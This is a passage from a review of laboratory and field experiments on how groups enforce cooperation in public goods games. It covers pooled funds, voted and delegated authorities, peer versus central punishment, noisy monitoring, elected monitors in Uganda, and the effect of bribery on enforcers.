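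| Decisions to contribute, over all rounds | 48.9% | 88.2% |

Students began with almost the same preferences in both versions, so the difference must come from what they experienced afterwards. Students who joined the pool paid into the fund in 54 of 1,149 decisions when it fined only free riders, and in 3,155 of 3,174 when it also fined non-payers.

The students also seem to have learned roughly as Sigmund and colleagues had assumed. After each round, they saw what every strategy in their group had earned, then had 15 seconds to choose again. They changed strategy 2,850 times, and 71% of those changes were to a strategy that was currently earning more.

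The students in Vienna earned about as much with a pool that fined non-payers as with peer punishment, averaging 4.46 and 4.49 units a round, including the 3 units that everyone received at the start. The fee took a quarter of the gain from full cooperation, whereas in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment it took almost half. Both experiments also tested peer punishment under unusually favourable conditions, because nobody could retaliate or fine a contributor.

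### Voting for an authority

People seldom punish others for failing to punish. In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (2014), Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues found that whether people choose an authority that does so depends on how they choose. Their 25 groups of five students in Kiel played for the same stakes as Traulsen and colleagues' groups, but taxpayers shared the cost of the authority. A lone taxpayer paid about €0.50, while five taxpayers paid about €0.15 each. One taxpayer was enough to establish the authority, which took €1 for each offence. Players knew whether it existed before they decided whether to contribute.

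If the authority fines only free riders, paying the tax is a volunteer's dilemma. Selfish players who cannot coordinate each pay with a probability of 25.6%, so 23% of the time nobody pays, and they earn €0.73 on average. If the authority also fines tax evaders, everyone can safely pay and earn €0.90. The students played under both rules in turn. Fining tax evaders raised the share of cooperators from 61% to 97% and average earnings from €0.63 to €0.86. The same change had reduced earnings in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment because the tax was higher there. Five taxpayers paid €2.50 in total, compared with €0.75 in Kiel.

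The groups then played 15 more rounds, this time choosing between the two rules. Fifteen groups held a secret ballot that bound every member throughout, and 12 of them chose to fine tax evaders. In the other ten groups, each player chose a rule at the start of every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. Only two of these groups began with at least half their members in favour of fining tax evaders, although all ten had earned more under that rule. Average earnings were €0.86 in the groups that voted and €0.64 in those whose members chose individually.

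Questionnaire answers suggest that many players who chose individually hoped everyone would play fair without an authority. They gradually changed their minds, and the share who chose to live under fines for tax evaders rose from 20% in the first five rounds to 55% in the last five. It might have risen further in a game as long as the one in Vienna.

Unlike an individual choice, the ballot bound other people and held for 15 rounds. Hilbe and colleagues think each feature may have helped, but their experiment cannot separate their effects. Hobbes's covenant also binds everyone who joins it, but permanently.

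### Punishing non-payers first

In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, one payment of €0.50 could take €1 from each of four people, but real authorities often have too little money to punish everyone. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, gave their authority a limited budget and varied the order in which it punished offenders. They used the four-player game described earlier and gave every member another 9 tokens to keep or pay into a fund. The authority used the fund to confiscate everything the worst offender had, then moved on to the next, until the fund ran out. Each token in the fund could remove one token from offenders when punishment was weak and three when it was strong.

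Suppose all four members pay their 9 tokens into the fund, but two of them contribute nothing to the common pot. Each of these free riders has 36 tokens. A weak fund can remove 36 tokens in total, which is enough to punish only one of them. A strong fund can remove 108, which is enough to punish both and leaves 36 for punishing anyone who has not paid into the fund.

With weak punishment, members paid more into the fund if it punished non-payers first, or punished only them, than if it started with free riders. Contributions to the common pot were highest when the fund punished non-payers first and free riders second. With strong punishment, the order made no difference, and both orders produced more cooperation than fining only free riders.

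Ozono and colleagues explain this by the kind of game each rule creates. Paying into a fund that punishes non-payers is an assurance game. If three members pay 9 tokens each, the fourth can save 9 by refusing but may lose up to 27, whereas if nobody pays, the fund can't punish anyone. A fund that punishes non-payers first therefore fills up and has money left to punish free riders. A weak fund that punishes free riders first may spend everything on them, and members can then refuse to pay without being punished. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* supports the general idea with a model that has an optimal balance between punishing non-punishers and punishing free riders.

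Groups cooperated more when their weak fund punished non-payers first, but they did not end up richer than the others, because members kept paying into the fund after everyone had begun to contribute. The fund also built up a larger surplus, which a ruler could have kept. When the fund punished only non-payers, members paid to avoid punishment but largely failed to cooperate. Ozono and colleagues warn that a selfish ruler would be happy with this arrangement, and that it could lead to tyranny if people cannot easily leave.

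### Relying on the strongest member

A group can sometimes manage without a fund if one member can punish more cheaply than the others. Diekmann and Przepiorka studied this in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (2015). Their participants, 216 students in Zurich, played 30 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. One member could steal 50 units from each of the other three. Any one victim could then pay to recover the money for all three. From the sixteenth round, a thief whose victims recovered the money also lost 60 units.

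In some groups, recovery cost all three victims the same, while in others it cost one "strong" victim 10 units less than the other two. The cost was either well below or slightly above the 50 units that a victim would recover.

| Cost of recovering the money | Thefts in which at least one victim acted | Thefts in which exactly one victim acted | Members who stole when thieves faced a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
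| 25 for every victim | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| 25 for one victim, 35 for the others | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| 55 for every victim | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| 55 for one victim, 65 for the others | 60% | 53% | 41% |

Making punishment more expensive for two of the three victims made it more common. When all three had the same costs, each could wait for someone else to punish. When one victim could punish at a slightly lower cost, the others left it to that person without any discussion, and that person usually punished, even when doing so meant losing 5 units.

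With the penalty, theft stops being profitable on average once the chance of punishment exceeds 150/210, or 71%. Victims reached this level only when recovering the money cost less than it was worth, and they were well above it when their group had a strong member. Inequality thus helped the group deter theft, although one person carried most of the burden.

Diekmann and Przepiorka connect their result to the idea that "violence specialists" kept order before there were states, and that coalitions of these specialists later formed institutions. Their experiment differs greatly from that history because the experimenters gave one member the advantage at random, the groups broke up after every round, and the other victims never lost the ability to punish. The experiment shows how a group might come to depend on one punisher, but not how that person could gain sole power.

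### Handing over the power to punish

In Hobbes's account, subjects transfer their power to an authority. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players do this in a public goods game with groups of five and an MPCR of 0.3. Each member began with a punishment power of 1, so each unit they spent on punishment took one unit from the target. Before every round, members could give any part of their power to others at no cost. A member who held all the group's power could take five units from the target for each unit spent.

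A player who kept all 20 units instead of contributing them gained 14. A player with a power of 1 had to spend 14 units to cancel that gain, but could spend no more than 10. The cost falls to 7 units with a power of 2, and to 2.8 with a power of 5. Concentrating power therefore makes deterrence possible without increasing the group's total power.

The 350 students in Maastricht who took part played 20 rounds. Contributions rose slightly in the 27 groups that could transfer power and declined in the 16 groups whose members always kept a power of 1. Gross and colleagues also ran 27 groups in which each member's power followed that of a counterpart in a group that could transfer power. Power was just as concentrated in these groups, but contributions still declined, so it mattered that members could choose whom to empower.

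Members who punished little, known as second-order free riders, were the most likely to give power away, and it went mainly to people who contributed and had already punished free riders. This helped enforcement by strengthening someone who was willing to punish. The other members did not punish the second-order free riders for leaving the job to someone else. Powerful members spent more on punishment and earned less than the group average, so greed does not explain their behaviour.

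Cooperation increased in 17 of the 27 groups and fell in the other ten. For most of the game, the unsuccessful groups transferred about as much power as the successful ones, but they spread it among several people or gave it to members who did not reliably punish free riders.

These powerful members had much less freedom than Hobbes's sovereign. They could use their power only to impose fines, at their own expense, and the others could take that power back before the next round. They also could not refuse the power, so some may have punished because the group expected them to. The experiment therefore shows that people can choose a suitable enforcer when the enforcer has nothing to gain from the position.

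### Why some groups never created a punisher

Ozono (2022), in *Centralized punishment systems to solve social dilemmas*, reports several preliminary experiments meant to produce a central punisher in a similar way. Members could give resources to anyone in the group and punish anyone. No group created a central punisher, even when one of its four members was richer than the rest and far better at punishing.

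Participants said afterwards that they did not know whether the person they supported would punish the right people. Some also disliked making a rich member richer. Those who received support rarely punished people who had not supported them, apparently because this would have looked selfish and overbearing. These results come from pilot studies and are weaker evidence than Gross and colleagues' 70 groups, but the participants' reasons suggest differences that could explain the disagreement.

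Participants in Maastricht could transfer power for free, and the recipient could not turn it into money. Ozono's participants had to give up their own resources, which the recipient might keep. They therefore faced the original problem of paying for enforcement, and also had to trust a particular person with the payment. Because its transfers were free, the Maastricht experiment leaves out much of what makes it hard to fund an authority.

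Players in Gross and colleagues' groups also knew more about the candidates. Before they could transfer power, they had played one round without punishment and one with it. Each player kept the same symbol throughout, so everyone could see who had contributed and who had punished. In the pool experiments, members did not need to judge anyone's character, because the fund followed a fixed rule. The students in Zurich did not have to give the strong member anything.

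Fines for non-payers made pools stable in Vienna and Kiel, but they may also be harder to impose when a person decides on them than when they follow from a rule. A group member who fines people for withholding support may look greedy, while a computer that fines tax evaders does not. Ozono suggests that charisma or competition between groups may have helped real rulers overcome this resistance.

### Groups that vote against what would help them

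Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, studied groups made up entirely of low contributors. They first had 116 students in Sweden play four rounds of an ordinary public goods game, with an endowment of 10 units each and an MPCR of 0.5. In each of ten sessions, they then put the four lowest contributors in one group and the four highest in another. The low contributors had given 3.3 units on average and the high contributors 8.7.

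These groups played under an institution that set a minimum contribution. Members could pay 1 unit to check another member at random. If the person had given less than the minimum, the checker earned a reward of 3 units and the offender paid a fine. For the first 16 rounds, the groups started with a low minimum and a low fine and voted after every second round on whether to change each of them by one unit. They then played four rounds under fixed weak rules and four under fixed strong rules, in random order, followed by four rounds without any institution. In the final round of each condition, the averages per member were:

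| Institution | Low contributors: contribution | High contributors: contribution | Low contributors: earnings | High contributors: earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 5.52 | 11.95 | 15.52 |
| Weak, imposed | 1.90 | 3.88 | 11.45 | 13.58 |
| Strong, imposed | 7.65 | 7.98 | 16.92 | 16.95 |
| Open to change by vote | 4.55 | 6.88 | 13.28 | 16.80 |

Under strong rules, the groups of low contributors cooperated almost as much as the groups of high contributors. They also gained more from strong rules, earning 5.5 units a round more than under weak ones, compared with 3.4 for the high contributors. Yet when the groups could vote, the low contributors were less willing to raise the fine. The high contributors ended with a higher fine in nine of the ten sessions, and the two groups ended with the same fine in the tenth.

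Eriksson and Strimling think people are reluctant to vote for punishing something they often do themselves, even when the punishment would lead everyone to change their behaviour and earn more. This reluctance is a problem for Yamagishi's structural theory if low contributors mostly want cooperation but fear exploitation, because such people should welcome sanctions. But Eriksson and Strimling sorted people by how much they gave, not by their reasons, so the low contributors may have included many who had little interest in cooperating.

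The voting procedure may explain much of the contrast with Kiel, where most groups chose the stricter authority. Students in Kiel had already played under both rules and chose between them in a single vote. The Swedish students voted before they had played under the strong rules, and could move towards them only one unit at a time. A slightly higher fine may cost free riders money without persuading them to contribute, so small increases could look like a mistake to people who did not foresee the benefits of larger ones. A change also needed more votes than any other option, and a group of four that split evenly kept its existing rule. The groups also differed in composition, since those in Kiel contained a mixture of people and the Swedish groups contained only one type. Another vote after the rounds under strong rules would have shown whether low contributors objected to strict enforcement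 itself or had failed to foresee its benefits.

The cooperative groups contributed less under weak rules than with no institution at all. Eriksson and Strimling suggest that members may have taken the low minimum as a guide to how much they should give, though the order of the rounds could also explain the difference. A group that builds an authority gradually may therefore have to go through a stage in which the authority lowers contributions.

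The low contributors were the least generous third of students in a country with high trust and little corruption. Eriksson and Strimling suspect that groups like theirs are more common where institutions work badly. They reanalysed Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's results for 15 countries and found that the option to punish raised contributions more in countries that business people and analysts considered less corrupt. If corrupt institutions discourage cooperation, and people who cooperate little then oppose stricter enforcement, a society could remain stuck with institutions that most of its members would be better off replacing. The correlation is consistent with this, but it cannot show whether corruption makes people less cooperative, uncooperative people make institutions corrupt, or something else causes both.

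## Central and peer enforcement compared, from 2011

A group that sets up a central authority can still do worse than if its members fined one another. A single enforcer avoids duplicate fines and revenge between members, but nobody can stand in if that enforcer is lazy, as peers can for a lazy member. Researchers have compared the two arrangements directly, and the results differ depending on who or what held the power.

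### An enforcer for hire

The best results for central enforcement come from *Gun for hire* (Andreoni and Gee, 2012), in which the enforcer was a computer program. Four players had five tokens each. Each token a player kept earned that player $3, and each token contributed earned all four players $2 apiece, so each player made $15 if nobody contributed and $40 if everybody gave everything. The program fined only the lowest contributor. The fine took away that player's advantage over the second-lowest contributor, plus $3. Players who tied for lowest all paid, and if all four gave the same amount but less than five tokens, each lost $3.

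Suppose the players contribute 1, 3, 4 and 5 tokens. The one who gave 1 earns $38, $6 more than the one who gave 3, and so pays a fine of $9. That leaves $29, but giving 4 tokens would have earned $35. The table shows what happens if one of the lowest contributors at a time switches to the contribution that would earn the most while the others keep their contributions unchanged.

| Contributions | Fine for each lowest contributor | Earnings after the fine | Best alternative |
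|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | $9 | $29 | give 4, earn $35 |
| 3, 4, 4, 5 | $6 | $32 | give 5, earn $36 |
| 4, 4, 5, 5 | $6 | $33 | give 5, earn $38 |
| 4, 5, 5, 5 | $6 | $35 | give 5, earn $40 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | none | $40 | none |

A small fine is enough because it only has to make the lowest contributor prefer to have been the second lowest. Since everyone wants to avoid being the lowest, contributions rise until everyone contributes everything they have and no one is fined. The enforcer also needs to know only the two lowest contributions. In Yamagishi's sanction fund, by contrast, the fine depended on how much members had paid into the fund, regardless of how far short the lowest contributor fell.

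Andreoni and Gee tested the program on 192 students, who joined a new group in every round. In some sessions the experimenters imposed it. In others, each member received a dollar before the round, and the group hired the enforcer if its members together offered at least $2. Smaller offers went back to the members. Groups hired it 85% of the time, and 72% of the time when members could also punish one another. Average results per member in the last ten rounds were:

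| Rounds 1 to 10 | Rounds 11 to 20 | Tokens contributed, out of 5 | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | Enforcer imposed | 4.57 | $37.28 |
| No punishment | Enforcer for hire | 4.16 | $35.44 |
| No punishment | Peer punishment | 4.11 | $30.69 |
| Peer punishment | Peer punishment and enforcer for hire | 3.67 | $31.87 |
| Peer punishment | Peer punishment | 2.33 | $22.89 |

After ten rounds without punishment, students contributed almost exactly as much under peer punishment as when they could hire the enforcer, but they earned 15% more with the enforcer. Peer punishment cost each student $5.86 a round in fees and fines, while punishment by the enforcer cost $1.35. The enforcer cost less overall because it had so little punishing to do, even though it cost 74 cents for each dollar it took from someone and peers spent only 33 cents.

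Members who could hire the enforcer also punished one another less. The cost of peer punishment fell from $4.74 a round to $1.03. Even in groups that had failed to hire the enforcer, it was only $2.08. Having the option to hire may therefore have made people less willing to punish, although groups that hire and groups that do not may differ in other ways.

The 40% gain in the lower half of the table probably overstates the enforcer's advantage, because peer punishment did far worse there than in the upper half, and Andreoni and Gee could not explain why. In the upper half, the enforcer's lead over peer punishment had shrunk by the last five rounds. The program was also an ideal enforcer, since it saw every contribution, always followed its rule and had no interests of its own. The experiment therefore shows that a group gains by replacing improvised punishment with a good rule that is enforced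 automatically, but a person who can choose whom to punish might do worse.

### One member with all the power

In *Promoting Cooperation*, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) reviewed two experiments that gave this choice to one group member, one by Rick O'Gorman, Joseph Henrich and Mark Van Vugt (2009) and the other by Jeffrey Carpenter, Shachar Kariv and Andrew Schotter (2012). Nosenzo and Sefton then ran their own experiment.

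| Experiment | Central punisher | Contributions | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Gorman and colleagues | a member drawn by lot each round | no significant difference | higher with a central punisher |
| Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter | the same member throughout | 33% central, 56% peer | higher with peers |
| Nosenzo and Sefton | the same member throughout | 55% central, 89% peer | highly variable with a central punisher |

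Nosenzo and Sefton suggest that rotating the job of punisher explains the different results of the two earlier experiments. If one person holds the job for the whole game and never punishes, the group has no protection, but if the job rotates, someone else soon gets the chance to punish. In some of the Japanese villages that Ostrom described, the eligible men similarly took turns as guard. The price of punishment may also matter, since it was high in O'Gorman and colleagues' experiment and low in the other. When each fine is expensive to impose, a group saves more by preventing several members from fining the same person.

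Nosenzo and Sefton's own experiment put 150 people in groups of three for ten rounds. Each token was worth 3 points to a member who kept it, or 2 points to every member if it was contributed. Each group also received 24 extra tokens a round, which their holders could keep or use to punish. Each token used to punish took 3 points from the target. In some groups every member had eight of these tokens, and in others one member, chosen at random, had all 24. Without punishment, people contributed 43% of their endowments. Peer punishment raised this to 89%. With a central punisher, people contributed 55%, which was not significantly more than without punishment.

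The central punishers had the means and a motive to deter free riding. A player who withheld everything gained 20 points. A punisher could cancel that gain with seven tokens, and so could deter both of the other members with 14 tokens, worth 42 points. If the two then contributed fully, the punisher gained 80 points in every round. Four of the ten groups with a central punisher looked like the successful peer groups. The other six looked like groups without punishment, because their punishers kept their tokens or used them erratically.

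If six people in ten make poor enforcers, choosing one permanent enforcer by lot leaves 60% of groups without effective punishment throughout. If the job rotates among three members, only 22% of groups have no good enforcer at all, but just 6% have a good one in every round. Rotation spreads the risk without making the average enforcer better. It helps most if members keep cooperating under a bad enforcer because they remember a good one.

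Central punishers also fined above-average contributors more often than peers did, and those fined responded by contributing less. Revenge cannot explain these fines, because nobody else in the group could punish. Nosenzo and Sefton suspect that peers restrain each other, since a member who fines contributors may be fined in the next round, while a central punisher cannot be.

Leaders did better in an experiment by Eline van der Heijden, Jan Potters and Sefton (2009), in which they punished by deciding how to divide the team's earnings. A leader raised contributions by 73% and earnings by 37% compared with automatic equal shares, though cooperation broke down under leaders who divided the money unfairly. The experiment did not include peer punishment, but it suggests that an enforcer who controls what members receive may need to spend less of their own money to sustain cooperation.

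### When nobody can see clearly who contributed

Peers and central punishers in these experiments saw exactly what everyone had given. Real enforcers make mistakes, which do harm even when the enforcer means well. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, tested whether a central punisher copes better than peers with poor information. In Bonn, 240 students played for 30 rounds in groups of five. Four members played the usual four-player game. The fifth, the "authority", received the same return from the pot but could not contribute. Either the four contributors could punish one another or only the authority could punish.

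Everyone saw the same report of each contribution. The report was always accurate in some groups, and accurate 75% or 50% of the time in others. A false report was equally likely to show any of the other possible amounts. If someone gave all 20 tokens, a false report always understated their contribution, so with 75% accuracy, at least one of four full contributors would appear to have held something back in 68% of rounds.

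Suppose an enforcer fines each member in proportion to the tokens that appear to be missing. The fine has to be higher than with perfect reports, because withholding a token changes the report less reliably, and honest members pay some of it:

| Accuracy of reports | Fine needed per missing token | Average fine for a full contributor | Each member's loss, including the cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
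| 100% | more than 0.60 | none | none |
| 75% | more than 0.83 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | more than 1.33 | 7.3 | 9.8 |

At 75% accuracy, deterring selfish players would use up a quarter of each member's 12-token gain from full cooperation, and at 50% it would use up about four-fifths. The loss is the same whether peers or a central punisher enforce cooperation, as long as both see the same reports and follow the same rule.

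In the experiment, noise did lower contributions over time under both arrangements. With perfect reports, the two did equally well, though most contributions were so close to the maximum that they left little room for a difference. They also did about equally well with 50% accuracy, where neither could sustain much cooperation. They differed only with 75% accuracy, where peers punished significantly more in the first 15 rounds and contributed significantly more in the last 15. The extra fines reduced their earnings early on, but the difference in net earnings was not significant in either half of the game.

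Members often punished people who appeared to have contributed more than others, and the authorities rarely did. Nosenzo and Sefton found the opposite, possibly because their central punisher was also a contributor and could compare contributions and earnings with the others. The authority in Bonn could not contribute, so no one could make them look bad by contributing more. The monopoly on punishment removed one source of harm but did not raise cooperation, perhaps because a group could still get an authority who punished too little.

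Fischer and colleagues also renumbered the contributors in every round, which made it hard to track any one person. An authority that keeps records could average out its errors over several rounds and learn who really withholds contributions. The experiment thus leaves out one advantage that a permanent authority might have over individuals.

People seem to consider how well they can observe contributions when they choose between central and peer enforcement. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015) let players move between groups with different kinds of punishment and varied how well they could observe contributions. In theory, players should have chosen a central authority unless observation was very poor, but the authority's success depended on how well people could observe contributions and on whether it avoided fining contributors. According to Nosenzo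 and Sefton, players preferred peer punishment in the version most like the earlier comparisons.

Another response to poor information is to punish the whole group when its total, which is easier to observe, falls short. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023), players who could commit in advance to collective punishment cooperated more than players who faced individual punishment or none. In *Strike one hundred to educate one*, Chapkovski (2021) found collective sanctions ineffective overall when the experimenter imposed them after random checks, and most participants called them unfair. The designs differ in other ways besides consent, but the contrast fits other evidence that people respond differently to punishment they have accepted beforehand.

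### Elected and appointed monitors

Choosing the enforcer by lot isolates the effect of concentrating power but leaves out the consent that Hobbes and Hardin both relied on. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman added consent in an experiment with Ugandan farmers. Between 2005 and 2009, an American-funded project had helped about 60,000 smallholders form more than 200 associations (Grossman 2011, *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*). Some associations were far better than others at getting members to cooperate.

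The experiment involved 1,541 farmers from 50 of these communities. They played two rounds of a public goods game without punishment and then continued with a monitor, who alone could punish. Some groups were assigned a monitor by lottery, and others elected one by secret ballot. The monitor neither contributed to the pot nor received anything from it. Farmers contributed more with a monitor chosen by lottery than with no monitor, and contributed the most with an elected one. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, attribute the additional increase under elected monitors to legitimacy.

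Fischer and colleagues note that elected monitors punished in much the same way as the other monitors, so differences in punishment do not explain these results. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) reports that elected monitors were more likely than the average farmer to be male and born locally, and were better educated and richer. Farmers may therefore have deferred to them partly because of the standing they already had in the community before the election.

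Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) separated the effect of voting from the effect of what people vote for. Their participants voted on whether to change the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation became stable, and a computer then decided at random whether to follow the vote or impose an outcome. Among people who had voted the same way, the change led to more cooperation when it came from the vote than when the computer imposed it. This supports Baldassarri and Grossman's interpretation, although the vote was on a rule rather than a person.

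In *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, Grossman and Baldassarri (2012) then looked at how the same farmers behaved in their own associations, where they faced a similar dilemma. Farmers who deferred more to the monitor in the game also cooperated more in their association. According to The Living Library's *NSF-funded Research on Elections and Cooperation*, members who considered their association's leaders legitimate also cooperated more. These results make it less likely that the farmers were only trying to please the experimenters. They do not establish that legitimacy caused the cooperation in the associations, because successful leaders may come to seem legitimate, and cooperative people may think better of their leaders.

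The Ugandan experiment compared ways of choosing a central monitor and did not include peer punishment. So it shows how a group can make a central enforcer more effective, but not that an elected enforcer works better than peer punishment.

Elections can also help by selecting suitable people. In Hamman, Weber and Woon's *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, groups handed their contribution decisions to an elected leader and usually reached full contribution, mainly by electing public-spirited leaders and replacing those who fell short. In some groups, however, a bare majority used its leader to exploit everyone else.

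Choosing the arrangement sometimes seems to matter more than the enforcer. In *Endogenous Institutions a network experiment* (2023), groups whose members had few links to one another contributed 8.6% more under a well-connected monitor they had elected than under one imposed on them. When such groups chose to have no monitor, contributions rose by 22%. Densely linked groups were more likely to do without a monitor, which fits Ellickson's view that close-knit neighbours can manage by themselves.

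### Mild laws and costly ones

Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006) found that even a fine too small to deter free riding by itself can improve compliance if the people subject to it consent. In *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, they compared a severe fine for free riding, a mild one and none. In the four-player game, any fine below 0.6 tokens for each token withheld would count as mild. The mild fine did little for compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much better when groups adopted it in a referendum.

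People who had voted for a mild law expected others to cooperate, and those who expected this tended to obey. This is Shinada and Yamagishi's indirect effect, with almost no direct effect. The law helped mainly by letting members learn that others wanted cooperation too. Groups that pass such a law probably contain more cooperative people, so part of the difference may have existed before the vote. A mild law may also fail where many members care only about their own earnings, because they have no reason to obey it.

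Voters face a harder decision when they must pay for an authority whether or not anyone offends. Suppose a state in the four-player game deters all free riding at a fixed cost of *c* tokens per member, so that each member nets 32 − *c*. With peer punishment, groups in the second wave of the 2026 integrative experiment achieved on average 68% of the possible gain from cooperation, which would give each member about 28.2 tokens here. For a group that does equally well, the state is better only if it costs less than 3.8 tokens per member. A group that polices itself better should be willing to pay less for a state.

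In *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, Thomas Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) let groups vote for formal sanctions with a fixed cost, peer punishment or no sanctions. In theory, peer punishment achieves nothing among selfish players, so they should have voted for formal sanctions whenever these cost less than the resulting cooperation was worth. Participants responded to the cost, but they chose peer punishment surprisingly often and used it well. Both peer punishment and mild formal sanctions worked better when groups had voted for them.

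In that experiment, the formal sanctions were designed in advance. Kenju Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2015), in *State or nature?*, let groups design their own, so voters could choose a fine that was too small or aim it at the wrong people. Formal sanctions were popular and efficient when they had no fixed cost, but peer punishment was more popular and more efficient when they did. With practice, groups aimed their formal sanctions better and made them more likely to deter. People's tendency to fine contributors when they had the chance also helped predict how they voted.

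These votes help explain why the students in Andreoni and Gee's experiment were so ready to hire an enforcer. The enforcer cost each member 50 cents on average and made possible a gain of $25. Few real authorities cost so little relative to what they deliver, and in a small group each member pays a larger share of the cost.

### The pooled evidence

According to Chapkovski, *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange, found that punishment was more effective when it was decentralised, while rewards worked equally well whether central or decentralised. Nosenzo and Sefton mention one explanation from the meta-analysis, that members may see a central punisher as an outsider and so feel less attached to the group.

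This is weaker evidence against Leviathan than it seems. The meta-analysis measured how much people cooperated rather than how much they earned, and Andreoni and Gee's experiment shows that two groups can contribute the same amount while one earns 15% more. The meta-analysis also compared averages across experiments that differed in many other ways. Chapkovski lists the cost of sanctions as the other main influence on their effectiveness, but cost is hard to separate from who imposes the sanction, because peers usually pay to punish while the experimenter often provides central sanctions for free. Paying to fine a free rider may show the others how seriously a member takes cooperation. The analysis predates most experiments that compare the two systems directly, including those on elected monitors.

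*Institutions and Cooperation*, a newer and much larger meta-analysis, covers 2,340 sets of results from the Cooperation Databank, a collection of experiments on social dilemmas. Games with sanctions had more cooperation, especially if groups stayed together. The estimates imply that if half the players would cooperate without sanctions, about 58% would cooperate under sanctions in groups that change every round, and about 63% in fixed groups. But these estimates don't separate peer sanctions from central ones, because games were coded only by whether they had sanctions.

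## Corrupt enforcers and what restrains them, from 2017

In most of these experiments, a central punisher could do no worse than fine the wrong people or nobody. Real rulers, police officers and judges can also use their power to enrich themselves. John Locke made this objection to absolute rule in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He wrote that people who submit to an absolute ruler because they fear one another guard against polecats and foxes but are content to be "devoured by lions".

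In the four-player game, the power to deter is hard to separate from the power to exploit. An enforcer who can take the about 12 tokens needed to deter a free rider can also demand 12 tokens from a contributor in return for leaving that person alone. A contributor who pays keeps 20 of the 32 tokens that full cooperation brings, no more than each player has without any cooperation.

In 2008 Yuval Samid and Ramzi Suleiman tested this possibility in the laboratory by comparing four kinds of authority, which they called non-coercive, moderately coercive, exploitative and dominating. In 2017 researchers turned to another problem, which is that an authority may start out willing to punish free riders and then find that they will pay to escape punishment.

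### The bribery game

In *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, Muthukrishna (2018) describes corruption as small-scale cooperation that undermines cooperation on a larger scale. A manager who gives a friend a job helps the friend at the firm's expense, and a bribe benefits the two people who agree on it. Muthukrishna and three colleagues measured the damage in an experiment published in 2017.

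The 274 participants, all living in Canada, played a public goods game in groups of four to seven. Each had ten points a round, and a computer picked one member at random as leader for that round. The leader could use a fixed tax to punish any of the others. Unspent tax disappeared, so the leader lost nothing by punishing. In the ordinary version, the leader either punished a player or did nothing. In the bribery game, players could also offer points to the leader, who then chose whether to punish each player, accept that player's points or do neither. The leader could not do both, so an accepted bribe always protected the player from punishment. The instructions did not use the word "bribe".

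The marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.3 in some groups and 0.6 in others. With the lower return, a player who contributes all ten points loses seven and brings the leader three. If the player contributes nothing and gives the leader five points, the player loses five and the leader gains five. Both are two points better off than under full contribution, while each other member is three points worse off. With the higher return, a player who contributes everything loses four points and brings the leader six, so no bribe could make both better off. But a leader can still extort payments, because a player who expects a fine will pay almost the full amount of the fine to avoid it.

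When bribery was possible, contributions fell by 25%, or 1.4 points per player and round. Muthukrishna and colleagues then tried two kinds of transparency. In one, players saw how much the leader had contributed. In the other, they saw everything the leader had done, including which bribes the leader had taken, though not who had paid them. The paper gives its estimates in standard deviations, which the table converts into points at the rate implied by the overall result:

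| Return from the pot and power of the leader | Effect of allowing bribes | Further effect of showing the leader's contribution | Further effect of showing everything the leader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low return, weak leader | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Low return, strong leader | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| High return, weak leader | −1.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| High return, strong leader | −1.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

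A strong leader could take three points from a player for each tax point spent, and a weak leader only one. Strong leaders raised contributions when the return was low and there was no bribery, but lowered contributions when there was bribery. They were about twice as likely as weak leaders to accept bribes, since players had more to fear from them. This contradicts the usual advice to give an enforcer more power when cooperation is hard to sustain.

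Transparency did harm when the leader was weak and the return low. Leaders in those groups contributed little, and players who saw this learned that giving little was normal, which gave conditional cooperators good reason to cut back. In Muthukrishna's view, transparency in a poor country with a weak state shows people how much to pay in bribes rather than discouraging them from paying. With a strong leader and a low return, full transparency reversed almost nine-tenths of the loss that bribery had caused. Showing only the leader's contribution made no difference there, so a reform that reveals one part of an official's conduct may achieve much less than one that reveals all of it.

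Participants who had lived in more corrupt countries were somewhat more willing to take bribes as leaders. Those whose families came from such countries were less willing, a pattern driven mostly by Canadian-born participants. Muthukrishna and colleagues suspect that the first group had absorbed those countries' norms and that the second was reacting against a stereotype.

The leader changed at random every round, so leaders who took bribes did not risk losing their position or reputation. The experiment therefore shows the effects of bribery when nothing restrains the enforcer except, in some groups, knowing that others are watching. Real officials usually stay in office long enough that taking bribes could lose them their position or reputation.

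### How to pay an enforcer

One possible restraint is to give the enforcer a stake in the group's success. Singapore, for example, ties ministers' salaries partly to national income. Muthukrishna and colleagues imitated this by making leaders contribute all ten of their points. The rule could backfire when leaders were weak and the return was low, perhaps because leaders took bribes to recover their contributions, though the researchers found this result hard to interpret. The rule also didn't make bribes less attractive. With an MPCR of 0.3, a leader still gained 0.3 points when another player contributed a point and a whole point when that player paid it as a bribe.

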